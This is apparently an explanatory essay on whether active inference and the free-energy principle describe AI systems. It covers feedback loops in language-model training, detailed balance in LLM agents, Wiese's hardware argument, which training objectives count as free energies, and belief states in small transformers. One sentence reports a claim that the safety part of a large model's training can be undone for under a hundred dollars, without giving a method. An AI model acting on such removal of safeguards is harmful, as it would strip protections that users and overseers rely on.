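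The argument therefore seems too weak to justify the word "drive". Ordinary training adjusts the weights using text that is already fixed, so it cannot reward a computation for having shaped that text. It would reinforce a computation that only predicted the popular explanation just as much as the one that made the explanation popular. The feedback across generations may still be real and important. To show a drive, researchers would have to find that training favours certain outputs because they make later text more predictable.

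### Does a passive model understand what it predicts?

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues think that the lack of action matters more than this. They grant that brains and generative AI both rely on generative models, but an organism's model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of the organism's actions. Organisms can intervene in the world, so they keep testing their best models, and the paper argues that this is essential to "genuine understanding". Generative AI learns its models passively. On this view, a language model's words lack the grounding in bodily experience that gives words their meaning, and without that grounding the model has no sense that the outcome matters.

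*Predictive Minds* disputes how deep this difference goes and predicts that most of it will disappear as the feedback loop tightens. The argument for grounding has some force when it comes to learning about causes. Someone who has only watched barometers and storms might conclude that forcing the needle down brings rain, and trying it once would correct them. But text contains many reports of other people's attempts, so a model that never acts can still learn how interventions turn out, though it can't choose an experiment to resolve its own uncertainty. The disagreement is mainly about how much this limitation matters, and "genuine understanding" isn't defined by a test that would settle it. Kulveit's guess about cause and effect also puts him closer to Pezzulo and colleagues than his paper suggests.

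Language models and biological agents also differ in their goals. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), past text and the statistics of language drive a language model's predictions. A biological agent's predictions depend both on its history and on the requirement that its future sensations come from its own steady-state distribution, such as the expectation of 37°C in the earlier temperature example. Kulveit accepted in the interview that training on text alone supplies no equivalent, but suggested that later training, which pushes the model towards what a helpful assistant would say, may hold some of its beliefs fixed in a similar way. Filan doubted that these beliefs could be deeply ingrained, because people can undo the safety part of this training in very large models for less than a hundred dollars.

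### Which loop do agents close?

By 2026, agents were receiving their own earlier outputs as input within a single run, along with information about how well those outputs had done. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes an agent that searches for a formula to fit a set of measurements. Software gives a language model a description of the data and a formula from an earlier round, and the model proposes new formulas. A separate program scores each proposal against the data and stores it in a database, which supplies examples for later prompts.

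This procedure doesn't change the models' weights. The agent's findings are stored in the database and the prompt, so another agent that starts without these has none of the findings. This is the loop that Kulveit said was already closed at runtime, except that a scoring program replaces the user. His predictions concern the loop from use back into training, so even a very capable agent of this kind doesn't test them. For the experiment described below, Song and colleagues also set the agent to choose its examples almost uniformly from the database, which improved coverage but removed most of the scores' influence on which formulas were chosen.

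### Detailed balance

They were interested in something else, a statistical regularity in how such agents move from one output to the next. Detailed balance is the condition that, in the long run, traffic between any two states is the same in both directions:

π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g)

Here π(f) is the long-run share of time that the process spends in state f, and P(g|f) is the probability that g comes next after f. If the condition holds, one can give every state a number V, called its potential, such that

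ln( P(g|f) / P(f|g) ) = V(f) − V(g)

The potential V equals −ln π up to a constant, so it is the surprise of the state under the steady-state distribution π. The differences in V around any closed path must add up to zero. Suppose a process moves from A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.6 each, and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. The log ratios of its forward to backward probabilities add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, instead of zero, because the process circulates more in one direction than the other.

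In their main experiment, Song and colleagues gave a model a word whose letters, numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26, add up to 100 (as in WIZARDS or BUZZY), and the model had to produce another such word. They ran 20,000 generations on each of three commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

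Starting from PERSONAL, Claude answered ATTITUDE in all 3,500 recorded attempts. Starting from ATTITUDE, it answered PERSONAL in 31 of 3,542 attempts and mostly failed to find a valid new word. The log ratio of these two rates is 4.74, so PERSONAL lies 4.74 higher in potential. But any single pair of words yields some difference in potential, and only a closed path of three or more words can contradict detailed balance. Claude's data contain no such path, because every pair with transitions in both directions includes ATTITUDE, so they could not have contradicted detailed balance.

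GPT-5 Nano used a wider range of words, so the researchers could run a real test. They found 140 groups of three words with measured transitions between every pair, and the sums around these loops were consistent with zero within the sampling error. They did the same for the formula-fitting agent, using 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. They also fitted a potential, V, to each set of data and calculated the correlation, r, between the observed log ratios and the fitted differences in V. Because the fitting produces some correlation by itself, they calculated a floor for r by sending the transitions to random targets. They calculated a ceiling from simulated data that had the same sample size and obeyed detailed balance exactly.

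| Task | Pairs of states | r | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with letter sum 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Formula fitting (several models) | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Five-letter words with S (Qwen2.5-72B) | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers with digit sum 15 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words with letter sum divisible by 10 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
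| Meaningless strings of integers (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless strings of integers (Qwen2.5, five sizes) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The tendency is clearest in formula fitting. Two of the additional tasks, run on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, rest on only 15 and 7 pairs, and the remaining one, at 0.58, is not far above the meaningless strings. Every measured value is below its ceiling, which Song and colleagues interpret as a real departure from detailed balance. The correlations also exclude pairs with observed transitions in only one direction. Formula fitting had 18,935 such pairs, most of them seen just once, and the researchers could check them only against a weaker inequality. The data support the paper's claim of a "tendency toward detailed balance", but give much less support to its suggestion that language models generate text by implicitly learning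 potential functions rather than rules and strategies.

Neither perfect detailed balance nor a departure from it would confirm the free-energy principle. A system in detailed balance has no solenoidal flow, like the marble in the bowl. The principle's formulas allow this case, but its proponents mostly state it for systems out of equilibrium, since living things depend on one-way processes such as feeding and breathing. *Is the `Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* describes active inference as a theory of agents that keep themselves far from thermodynamic equilibrium. A system that departs from detailed balance does have solenoidal flow, but so do many systems that perform no inference.

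This equilibrium is also a property of the sequence of words and formulas. The computers that produced the sequence consumed power throughout, so they were far from thermodynamic equilibrium. The result also depends on the scale of description. If a model sees only three tokens at a time and adds "on" to "the cat sat", its window becomes "cat sat on". It can't return to "the cat sat" in one step, because it can add tokens only at the end. Detailed balance therefore fails for single tokens, whatever the model has learned, and can appear only when the observer treats a whole answer as one state.

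The experiment also doesn't divide anything into inside and outside. Song and colleagues define a state as all the information that an agent retains at one step, which may include files and the results of tool calls. Without external states, there is no Markov blanket and no belief to ascribe. They estimate the potential V by a "least action principle", which shares little more than a name with the principle in physics to which Friston and his co-authors compare the free-energy principle. The action in the experiment measures how often transitions go against the ordering of states by V. A lower potential doesn't mean a more accurate belief either. The researchers emphasise that the formulas the models drift towards need not fit the data better.

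### Does the hardware matter?

All of these candidates are programs running on computers, and some philosophers argue that this is a more basic reason to rule them out. In *Artificial consciousness*, Wiese (2024) asks what could separate a conscious system from one that merely simulates a conscious system. He and Friston had already drawn this distinction in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle* (2021). Wiese's answer concerns conventional computers, which have a von Neumann architecture, meaning that they keep data in a memory and process them elsewhere.

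The argument compares cause and effect in an organism with cause and effect in a computer that simulates it. In an organism, some internal states act directly on blanket states, and the blanket acts directly on the outside. When a computer simulates the organism and its surroundings, it stores numbers for the internal, blanket and external states at different places in its memory. None of these places acts directly on another, because the processor fetches a number, calculates with it and writes the result back. The simulated states influence each other in the pattern that the principle describes, but the physical states that represent them do not. Wiese concludes that matching causal flow is a plausible candidate for a necessary condition of consciousness in machines, but admits that he has no conclusive argument for it.

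The chips that run language models also move numbers between memory and arithmetic units, so they fail the condition as he states it. But his reason for caring about the condition applies to them less well. One could disconnect a brain made of silicon neurons from its sensors and connect it to a robot without rebuilding it, but one can't do this with the part of a conventional computer that simulates a brain if the same computer also simulates the brain's environment. A language model's users and websites are not simulated in its own memory, so an operator can disconnect the server from one set of users and connect it to another, or to a robot, without changing its internal structure.

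The most direct reply to Wiese is that the relevant system is the running program, not the chip. Kanai and Ma (2026) take a position of this kind in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, though they do not address his argument by name. They hold that a computation belongs to a physical system when its states are real, stable distinctions in that system and changing one of them changes what follows in the way the computation requires. Their example has two variables, x and y, each 0 or 1, and an input u. At every step, x takes the old value of y, while y becomes 1 if the old x differs from u and 0 otherwise. If a program holds the two values in registers and someone forces y to 1, x will be 1 at the next step, whatever route the signals take through the processor.

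Not every program qualifies under their account. A lookup table could store the correct output for each history of inputs, but it would contain nothing that one could set to 1 to change y. A circuit with a separate set of components for each time step, each used once, has no single lasting part that plays the role of y. A forward pass resembles that circuit, since each layer runs once and passes its result on. But when a model generates text, the context is a lasting part. Changing a word in it changes what the model computes at every later step while the word remains there.

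For the description claim, the reply seems sufficient. The principle's conditions apply to whichever variables an observer has chosen, and which influences count as "direct" depends on that choice. A coarse description of two neurons also leaves out the chemical steps between them. If an observer records a program's variables once per completed update, the processor is left out in the same way. If the observer instead records every clock cycle, everything passes through the processor and the boundary disappears. Wiese could accept all this, because he agrees that a conventional computer might run the right computations and denies only that running them is enough for consciousness. The principle can't settle whether it is enough.

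A drawback of treating the program as the system is that each conversation then has a boundary only in software, because one server typically handles many users' conversations on the same chips at once. Other software maintains that boundary by keeping the conversations apart, and the operator decides how long it lasts. Wiese notes a related contrast with organisms, which continue to exist partly because of the computations they perform. A server that predicts text badly keeps running until someone turns it off, whereas a bacterium falls apart if it stops regulating itself.

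## Which machine-learning objectives are variational free energies?

The training claim is easier to check than the description claim because it requires only a training objective with the form of F, not a boundary or a steady state. Some widely used objectives have exactly that form, while others have it only under assumptions that their developers did not make.

### Autoencoders and next-token prediction

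The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, minimises a free energy by construction. It has two networks. An encoder takes an observation o, such as an image, and outputs q(s), usually a bell curve over a short list of numbers that serves as a code for the image. A decoder takes a code s and outputs a distribution over images, p(o|s). The designers also choose a prior over codes, p(s). Training adjusts both networks to lower

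E_q[−ln p(o|s)] + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s))

The first term is inaccuracy and the second is complexity, so the sum is F.

After training, the encoder outputs q for a new image in one pass, without calculating F or adjusting q step by step to lower F. In this it resembles the farmer's chart. The training claim is true of the encoder, but not the computation claim.

Developers often multiply the complexity term by a weight. If the weight is above 1, the loss is at least as large as F and so still bounds the surprise from above, but a weight below 1 can make the loss smaller than the surprise. For example, at the farmer's exact posterior, inaccuracy is 0.379 and complexity is 0.219, which add up to the surprise of 0.598. A weight of 0.5 reduces the total to 0.488.

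In pretraining, a language model's total loss on a text equals the text's surprise under the model. The loss on each token is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses add up to 2.303 nats, which is also −ln of 0.1, the product of the three probabilities.

This objective has no explicit hidden state, no q and no KL divergence from a posterior. It is the quantity that F bounds, so it is a free energy only in the trivial sense that a bound with no gap equals what it bounds. The loss has no term for a text's topic or its author's intentions. The network may come to represent them anyway, but establishing this requires examining the trained network, not just the objective.

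### Tuning with a KL penalty

Developers usually go on to tune a language model towards outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would choose. They then adjust the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that this second step is variational inference.

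Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a text x, π(x) the probability under the model being tuned, r(x) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Developers maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Dividing by −β gives a quantity to minimise:

−J(π)/β = E_π[ln π(x) − ln( π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) )]

This has the form of F, with π in place of q and the product π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) in place of the joint distribution. If Z is the sum of that product over all texts, then dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

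π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

and one can rewrite the objective as

−J(π)/β = KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. In Bayesian terms, the original model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood, and the tuned model is the approximate posterior.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² = 1.478, and their sum, Z, is 2.278. The optimal probabilities are 0.351 and 0.649, and the minimum free energy is −ln 2.278 = −0.823.

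| Probabilities of the two answers | Expected reward | KL from the original model | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 (no tuning) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.400 |
| 0.351, 0.649 (optimum) | 0.649 | 0.474 | −0.823 |
| 0, 1 (highest reward only) | 1 | 1.609 | −0.391 |

Without the penalty, the best policy is the one in the last row. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety does not increase expected reward. With the penalty, collapse scores slightly worse here than no tuning. The optimum depends strongly on the penalty's weight, β. The second answer has a probability of 0.9998 at β = 0.1 but only 0.234 at β = 5.

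A free energy of −0.823 looks wrong, because the surprise of a discrete observation can't be negative. Korbak and colleagues avoid this by requiring rewards of at most zero, so that the exponentiated reward can be the probability that a text counts as "optimal". Lowering both rewards in the example by 1 leaves the optimal probabilities at 0.351 and 0.649 and raises the minimum to 1.177, which is −ln 0.308. This is a genuine surprise, but nobody observes that a text is optimal. Korbak and colleagues assume it and infer which texts would explain it.

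Suppose a developer leaves the original model unchanged but filters its drafts, accepting every draft of the second answer and accepting drafts of the first with probability e⁻², or 0.135. The fraction of drafts accepted is then 0.308, and of those, 35.1 per cent are the first answer and 64.9 per cent the second. Korbak and colleagues describe such filtering as another way to approximate the same posterior. The filtered system behaves exactly like the tuned one although no process has lowered a free energy, so one can't establish the training claim from behaviour.

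The language model also changes roles between the two phases. In the first phase it is the generative model, and training fits it to a fixed body of text, which is learning in active-inference terms. During tuning it is the approximate posterior, and the hidden variable it "infers" is its own output. The external world affects tuning only through the people whose choices shaped the reward model. The identity is exact, but it does not make the tuned model an agent that infers the causes of what it senses.

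Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL divergence degrades the model, while generative distributional control gets comparable results by minimising a divergence that no reward function reproduces. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) restates the case for the Bayesian view. But generative distributional control minimises KL(π* ‖ π), in which the target comes first, whereas in F's divergence the adjustable distribution comes first. Its success is therefore evidence for aiming at a target distribution, but not for variational free energy in particular.

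The 2022 paper acknowledges that the Bayesian view leaves some findings unexplained, such as why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model during tuning. The view also gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β. It covers only tuning with a penalty, because the identity involves dividing by β, which is impossible when β is zero.

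### World models that predict embeddings

A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, often in response to actions. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding, z, and a predictor uses the previous embedding and the action to produce ẑ, a prediction of the next embedding. The loss is the squared distance between ẑ and z. Because the system never reconstructs the image, it doesn't have to model every visual detail. The drawback is that prediction becomes trivial if the encoder gives every image the same embedding. Developers prevent this "collapse" by adding a term called a regulariser to the loss.

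Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, argue that the choice of regulariser determines whether the total loss is a valid free energy. SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, projects the embeddings onto many random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a bell curve. This pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The derivation has four steps:

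1. F is complexity minus accuracy, where accuracy is E_q[ln p(o|z)]. A JEPA has no decoder and so no p(o|z). Arnez and Gomez-Villa add ln p(o) to F and replace the accuracy term with I, the mutual information between embedding and observation, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The result is F⁺ = KL(q ‖ p) − I, where p is the predictor's distribution over the next embedding.
2. For an encoder without noise, I would be infinite. They therefore treat each embedding as if it carried a small, fixed amount of Gaussian noise. I is then the entropy of the embeddings minus a constant.
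3. If q and p are isotropic Gaussians centred on z and ẑ, then KL(q ‖ p) is ‖ẑ − z‖²/2σ² plus a constant, where σ² is the variance that the predictor's distribution allows for.
4. If SIGReg succeeds, the embeddings have a known distribution and therefore a known entropy, so I is a constant, I*.

The loss then equals F⁺ up to scale and constants:

F⁺ = ‖ẑ − z‖²/2σ² + C − I*

This reading is valid only if the encoder adds constant noise and SIGReg has made the embeddings isotropic and Gaussian. Real JEPAs add no such noise, and Arnez and Gomez-Villa call the noise an "interpretive device". SIGReg makes the embeddings exactly isotropic and Gaussian only in the limit of unlimited data and test directions. With less of either, the error in F⁺ is as large as the remaining error in the entropy.

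An older regulariser, VICReg, controls only the variances and covariances of the embeddings, which set an upper bound on their entropy. Training can raise this bound without raising the entropy itself. For example, embeddings spread evenly through a cube get the same score as Gaussian embeddings with the same variance, but their entropy is 0.176 nats per dimension lower. For LeWorldModel, a recent system that uses SIGReg and has 192 embedding dimensions, the difference would be 34 nats. An overestimate of the entropy makes the estimate of F⁺ too low, so a low loss no longer guarantees a low free energy.

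That comparison is sound, but the paper's main claim, that F⁺ is an upper bound on surprise, does not follow from its definitions. Since F⁺ is F plus ln p(o), the inequality F ≥ −ln p(o) implies only that F⁺ ≥ 0. At the farmer's exact posterior, F is 0.598 and ln p(o) is −0.598, so F⁺ is zero, while the surprise is 0.598. Arnez and Gomez-Villa checked their algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but they entered the bound on surprise as a premise, so Lean could not detect the error. The loss still corresponds to F⁺, which differs from F by the surprise.

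They also compare the scores that JEPA planners use with expected free energy. The distance to a goal embedding corresponds to the fit with preferences, and disagreement among several predictors corresponds roughly to information about the model's parameters. They find no current JEPA planner that computes the remaining term, which rewards plans that lead to a wide variety of states.

*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) instead builds the probabilities into the architecture. The predictor of this Variational JEPA outputs a distribution over the next embedding instead of a single guess. Its loss is the average surprise of the target embedding under that distribution plus a weighted KL divergence of the target encoder's distribution from a fixed prior. Neither term contains the probability of the observation given the embedding, so the loss does not bound the surprise of the observation. Huang acknowledges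 that the model omits sensory likelihoods, preferences and the evaluation of plans, and describes it as a model of "belief dynamics rather than a full Active Inference agent".

Huang also tested whether such models ignore irrelevant noise. Each observation had 20 numbers, which mixed a four-dimensional signal with a distractor of adjustable strength. At the strongest setting, a variational autoencoder's code explained 50 per cent of the variance of the signal in test data. Variational JEPA reached 87 per cent, and an ordinary JEPA with no explicit probabilities reached 93 per cent. The variational autoencoder, whose loss is a free energy by construction, did worst, as expected, because the surprise of an observation depends on every part of it, and a code with only four numbers lowers F most by describing whatever varies most. The experiment is small and linear, and the ordinary JEPA's scores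 without a distractor and with the strongest one are identical to three decimal places, which makes the exact ranking doubtful. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better match to F makes a better representation.

### Free energy over weights

In all these cases the hidden variable is something about one example, such as the code for an image. One can also treat the weights of the network as hidden and the whole training set, D, as the observation:

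F_w = E_q[−ln p(D|w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

Here q(w) is a distribution over weights. Hinton and van Camp took this approach in 1993. Ordinary training does not minimise F_w, because it produces one set of weights rather than a distribution over them. With a common penalty on large weights, that set is the most probable one given the data and a Gaussian prior, but it is still only one set.

Minimising F_w during training is separate from lowering a free energy over hidden states during use. The weights would be the result of inference about the training set, but once they are fixed, the network might only map inputs to outputs.

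Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below and adjusts its own activity to reduce the errors. In the usual formulation, these adjustments lower a free energy defined over the activity. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, showed that under certain conditions predictive coding closely approximates backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change a network's weights. A network that lowers this free energy as its activity settles can therefore receive nearly the same weight changes as one that does not. So predictive coding is a possible way to train networks, but the result does not show that networks trained by backpropagation carry out predictive coding.

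Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses "free energy" for another quantity over weights:

F_n = −ln ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw

This quantity is the exact surprise of n training examples after averaging over all weights. It contains no approximate posterior, and F_w is an upper bound on it. For large n, it is roughly the total training loss of the best-fitting weights plus λ ln n, where λ is smaller when more combinations of weights fit almost equally well. A regular model with 10 parameters has λ = 5, so with 1,000 examples its λ ln n penalty is 34.5 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for a model with λ = 2. Bayesian inference would therefore favour the second model unless the first fitted the data better by more than 20.7 nats in total. The theory describes which solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer as data accumulate, but it does not imply that the chosen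 network performs inference about its inputs.

| Objective or quantity | Hidden variable | Observation | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Code for one image | The image | Generative model and approximate posterior |
| Next-token loss | None | The text | Generative model |
| Tuning with a KL penalty | The text | A stipulated "optimal" | Approximate posterior |
| JEPA with SIGReg | Embedding | Sensory input, with no explicit likelihood | Encoder and predictor |
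| F_w | Weights | Whole training set | Distribution over weights |
| F_n | Weights | Whole training set | Nothing, since it depends only on the model and the data |

### When does the label add anything?

Almost any loss can be turned into a surprise. If L(x) is the loss for an outcome x, one can define p(x) as exp(−L(x)) divided by its total over all outcomes. As long as that total is finite, L(x) equals −ln p(x) up to a constant. For example, if a thermostat is set to 20°C and its loss is the squared distance from 20, that loss is also the surprise of a temperature under a bell curve centred on 20, so the thermostat "expects" 20°C. Using the absolute distance instead would give a distribution with a sharper peak. Neither distribution improves predictions of what the thermostat will do. Huang's extension of Variational JEPA adds goals in the same way, by turning any cost function over embeddings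 into a prior.

Changing the generative model can also make a loss match a free energy when it didn't before. Suppose the autoencoder with a weight of 0.5 on complexity has a decoder that measures inaccuracy by squared error. If we halve the variance that the decoder assumes for each pixel, the same loss equals half of a proper free energy, up to an additive constant. This changes how we describe the network, but not the network itself or its training.

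The label is therefore informative only if something other than the loss fixes the generative model. SIGReg does poorly on this test. To make the two expressions match, Arnez and Gomez-Villa set σ² equal to the weight on the regulariser divided by 2I*. On this reading, if engineers double that weight because training is unstable, the agent comes to expect twice as much noise in its surroundings, although the surroundings haven't changed. Their paper also makes predictions, which nobody had tested when it appeared in July 2026. The most direct, that embeddings trained with SIGReg will have nearly the same spread in every direction, follows without free energy because SIGReg penalises unequal spread. The paper also predicts that planning costs will track success more closely with SIGReg than with VICReg. Confirming this would be more informative, but it would not show that free energy explains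 the difference.

Tuning with a KL penalty does better, because both parts of its generative model exist before tuning begins. The prior is the original language model, and the likelihood comes from a reward model that developers trained separately on human choices. Together with β, they determine how the tuned model should compare any two texts, x and y:

ln( π(x)/π(y) ) = ln( π₀(x)/π₀(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) )/β

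In the example, the original log ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's is −1.386. The reward adds 2, which gives 0.614, the log ratio of 0.649 to 0.351. Anyone with access to both language models, the reward model and β could check this equation on real texts. A large discrepancy would show that tuning had stopped short of the posterior or that the network could not represent it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish that failure from a badly chosen target, which the check would miss because a tuned model could satisfy the equation perfectly even if its reward model did not reflect what people want.

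## Do trained networks hold the beliefs that the account ascribes to them?

Neither a free energy in the training objective nor a synchronisation map establishes that a running network holds anything like q, the approximate posterior. To test whether it does, researchers have to compare the network's internal states with a posterior they calculated separately, which requires data with known hidden causes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from artificial data.

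A researcher may be able to calculate the posterior from a network's internal states even if the network does not hold that belief. For example, if a network stored only the words "heavy crop", a researcher who knew the farmer's numbers could calculate a probability of 0.818 for rich soil, but the researcher would be doing the inference. Researchers guard against this by allowing themselves only a simple read-out, usually a weighted sum of the activations. The belief they read out should also change with each observation as Bayes' rule requires, including in cases where a cruder rule gives a different answer. A network can also carry information that it does not use, so researchers need to check that altering the belief inside the network changes the outputs to match.

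### Reading a free energy off a network's equations

*Neural dynamics under active inference* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) proposes that in brains, the average firing rates of groups of neurons represent the probabilities in q, and the neurons' voltages change in proportion to the slope of F. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) goes in the opposite direction, starting from equations for how a simple network's activity and connections change. It works out what cost those changes reduce and compares it with a free energy.

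One neuron is enough to show the method. Its activity, x, lies between 0 and 1 and changes at a rate proportional to

−ln( x/(1 − x) ) + I

I is the neuron's total input, which is a weighted sum of the signals it receives plus a threshold term. Integrating this expression over x and reversing the sign gives a cost,

L = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − I x

and the activity always moves downhill on L. Now suppose that x is the probability, under q, that some hidden cause is present (s = 1) and not absent (s = 0). The free energy of that belief is

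F = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x ln( p(o,1)/p(o,0) ) − ln p(o,0)

The last term does not depend on x. The rest is the same as L if I equals the log ratio of the two joint probabilities.

A neuron of this kind can solve the farmer's problem. Suppose its signal is 1 for a heavy crop and 0 for a light one, with a weight of 3.583 and a threshold term of −2.079. After a heavy crop, its input is 1.504 and its activity settles at 0.818. After a light crop, its activity settles at 0.111. These are the exact posterior probabilities of rich soil given each crop.

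Isomura and his co-authors matched the terms in the same way for a two-layer network that acts on its surroundings. Activity in the middle layer corresponds to beliefs about hidden states, activity in the output layer to beliefs about decisions, connection strengths to the parameters of the generative model, and thresholds to priors. Connection strengths must also change in the direction that reduces L. This gives a learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, along with a stabilising term. In the output layer, a delayed signal between 0 and 1 measures how badly past decisions turned out, and a value above 0.5 reverses the strengthening. Simulated networks learned to cross mazes, and failed much more often when the signal came without a delay. The researchers could also estimate a network's priors from its activity and use them to predict how it would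 learn in new mazes.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Activity and connections both descend the same cost.
- Neurons add up weighted inputs, and their activity settles on an S-shaped function of the total.
- A modulating signal adjusts learning after the event.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do not satisfy the first two. A transformer calculates its activations in a single pass instead of adjusting them repeatedly to reduce a cost function. Its attention mechanism also makes the influence of one token on another depend on the text as well as on the weights. Isomura and colleagues also cite the complete class theorem, which covers far more systems. It guarantees that any admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal under some generative model and priors, but it doesn't specify which ones.

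For the networks it covers, the proof supports a limited form of the computation claim. The network's activity serves as q and changes in the way that lowers F. But the generative model comes from the network's own weights, so the beliefs are correct only relative to that model, and whether they fit the world depends on what the network has learned. If the farmer's neuron had a weight of −1 and no threshold term, a heavy crop would bring its activity to 0.269. The neuron would still descend a free energy, but for a model in which heavy crops suggest poor soil. The paper acknowledges that such a network is typically suboptimal, because its implicit priors need not match the true ones.

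### A test with living neurons

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested whether the matching can predict learning in real cells. They grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and sent pulses through 32 of them. Two hidden on-off sources determined the pulses. Half of the 32 electrodes followed the first source 75 per cent of the time and the second source otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second, although each of the 32 electrodes carried a mixture of the two.

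The researchers fitted their model to the first ten sessions and used it to predict the remaining 90. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in the final session. However, the researchers did not measure the connection strengths directly but estimated them by fitting the same model to later data. They also used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable. Both changes disrupted learning, as did changing the prior from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 in simulations, but many other kinds of interference would presumably impair learning too.

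The predictions are a success for this model of these neurons, but any theory that led to the same learning rule would have made them too. They therefore support a specific generative model and learning rule, not the free-energy principle itself. The cells also could not influence the pulses they received, so the experiment tested perception and learning but not action.

Later work applies the same networks to more tasks. *Transferring active inference to newly encountered prism-shifted environments* uses them to model how people adjust their reach when prisms shift their view. Isomura (2024), in *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence*, extends the matching to natural selection and to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The networks store data in connections that change quickly. In simulations, they learned to add 16-digit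 binary numbers from images of handwritten digits and to distinguish ten Turing machines by their outputs.

Isomura concludes that one can derive any algorithm as descent on an energy of this kind. If so, knowing that a particular network descends such an energy does not help identify which algorithm it runs.

### Belief states in small transformers

The best evidence about transformers comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed to study chaotic systems. The theory describes what an observer has to keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) derived their hypothesis from it in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* and cited none of the literature on free energy. Their "belief state" is nevertheless the exact posterior over hidden states.

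They trained a small transformer, with four layers and activations of 64 numbers, on text from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The process, called Mess3, has three states, labelled here A, B and C after the letter each emits most often. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

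An ideal observer who knows these numbers updates a belief η, written as a row of three probabilities, after each letter x:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / ( η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1 )

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given state to another and emitting x. The **1** in the denominator is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The table gives the resulting beliefs for a few short texts.

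| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C | Probability that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |
| B A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 | 0.504 |
| A A A B | 0.567 | 0.398 | 0.035 | 0.487 |

A network that only counted letters could not distinguish AB from BA. One that used only the last two letters would treat AAAB like AB, whereas the ideal observer concludes that the B after three As was more likely a stray letter than a change of state. The beliefs for all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, when they are plotted inside a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.

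The transformer's training data did not include the hidden states. After training, Shai and his co-authors recorded its activations for all possible inputs and used ordinary linear regression to find the weighted sums that best reproduced the ideal beliefs. These sums reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

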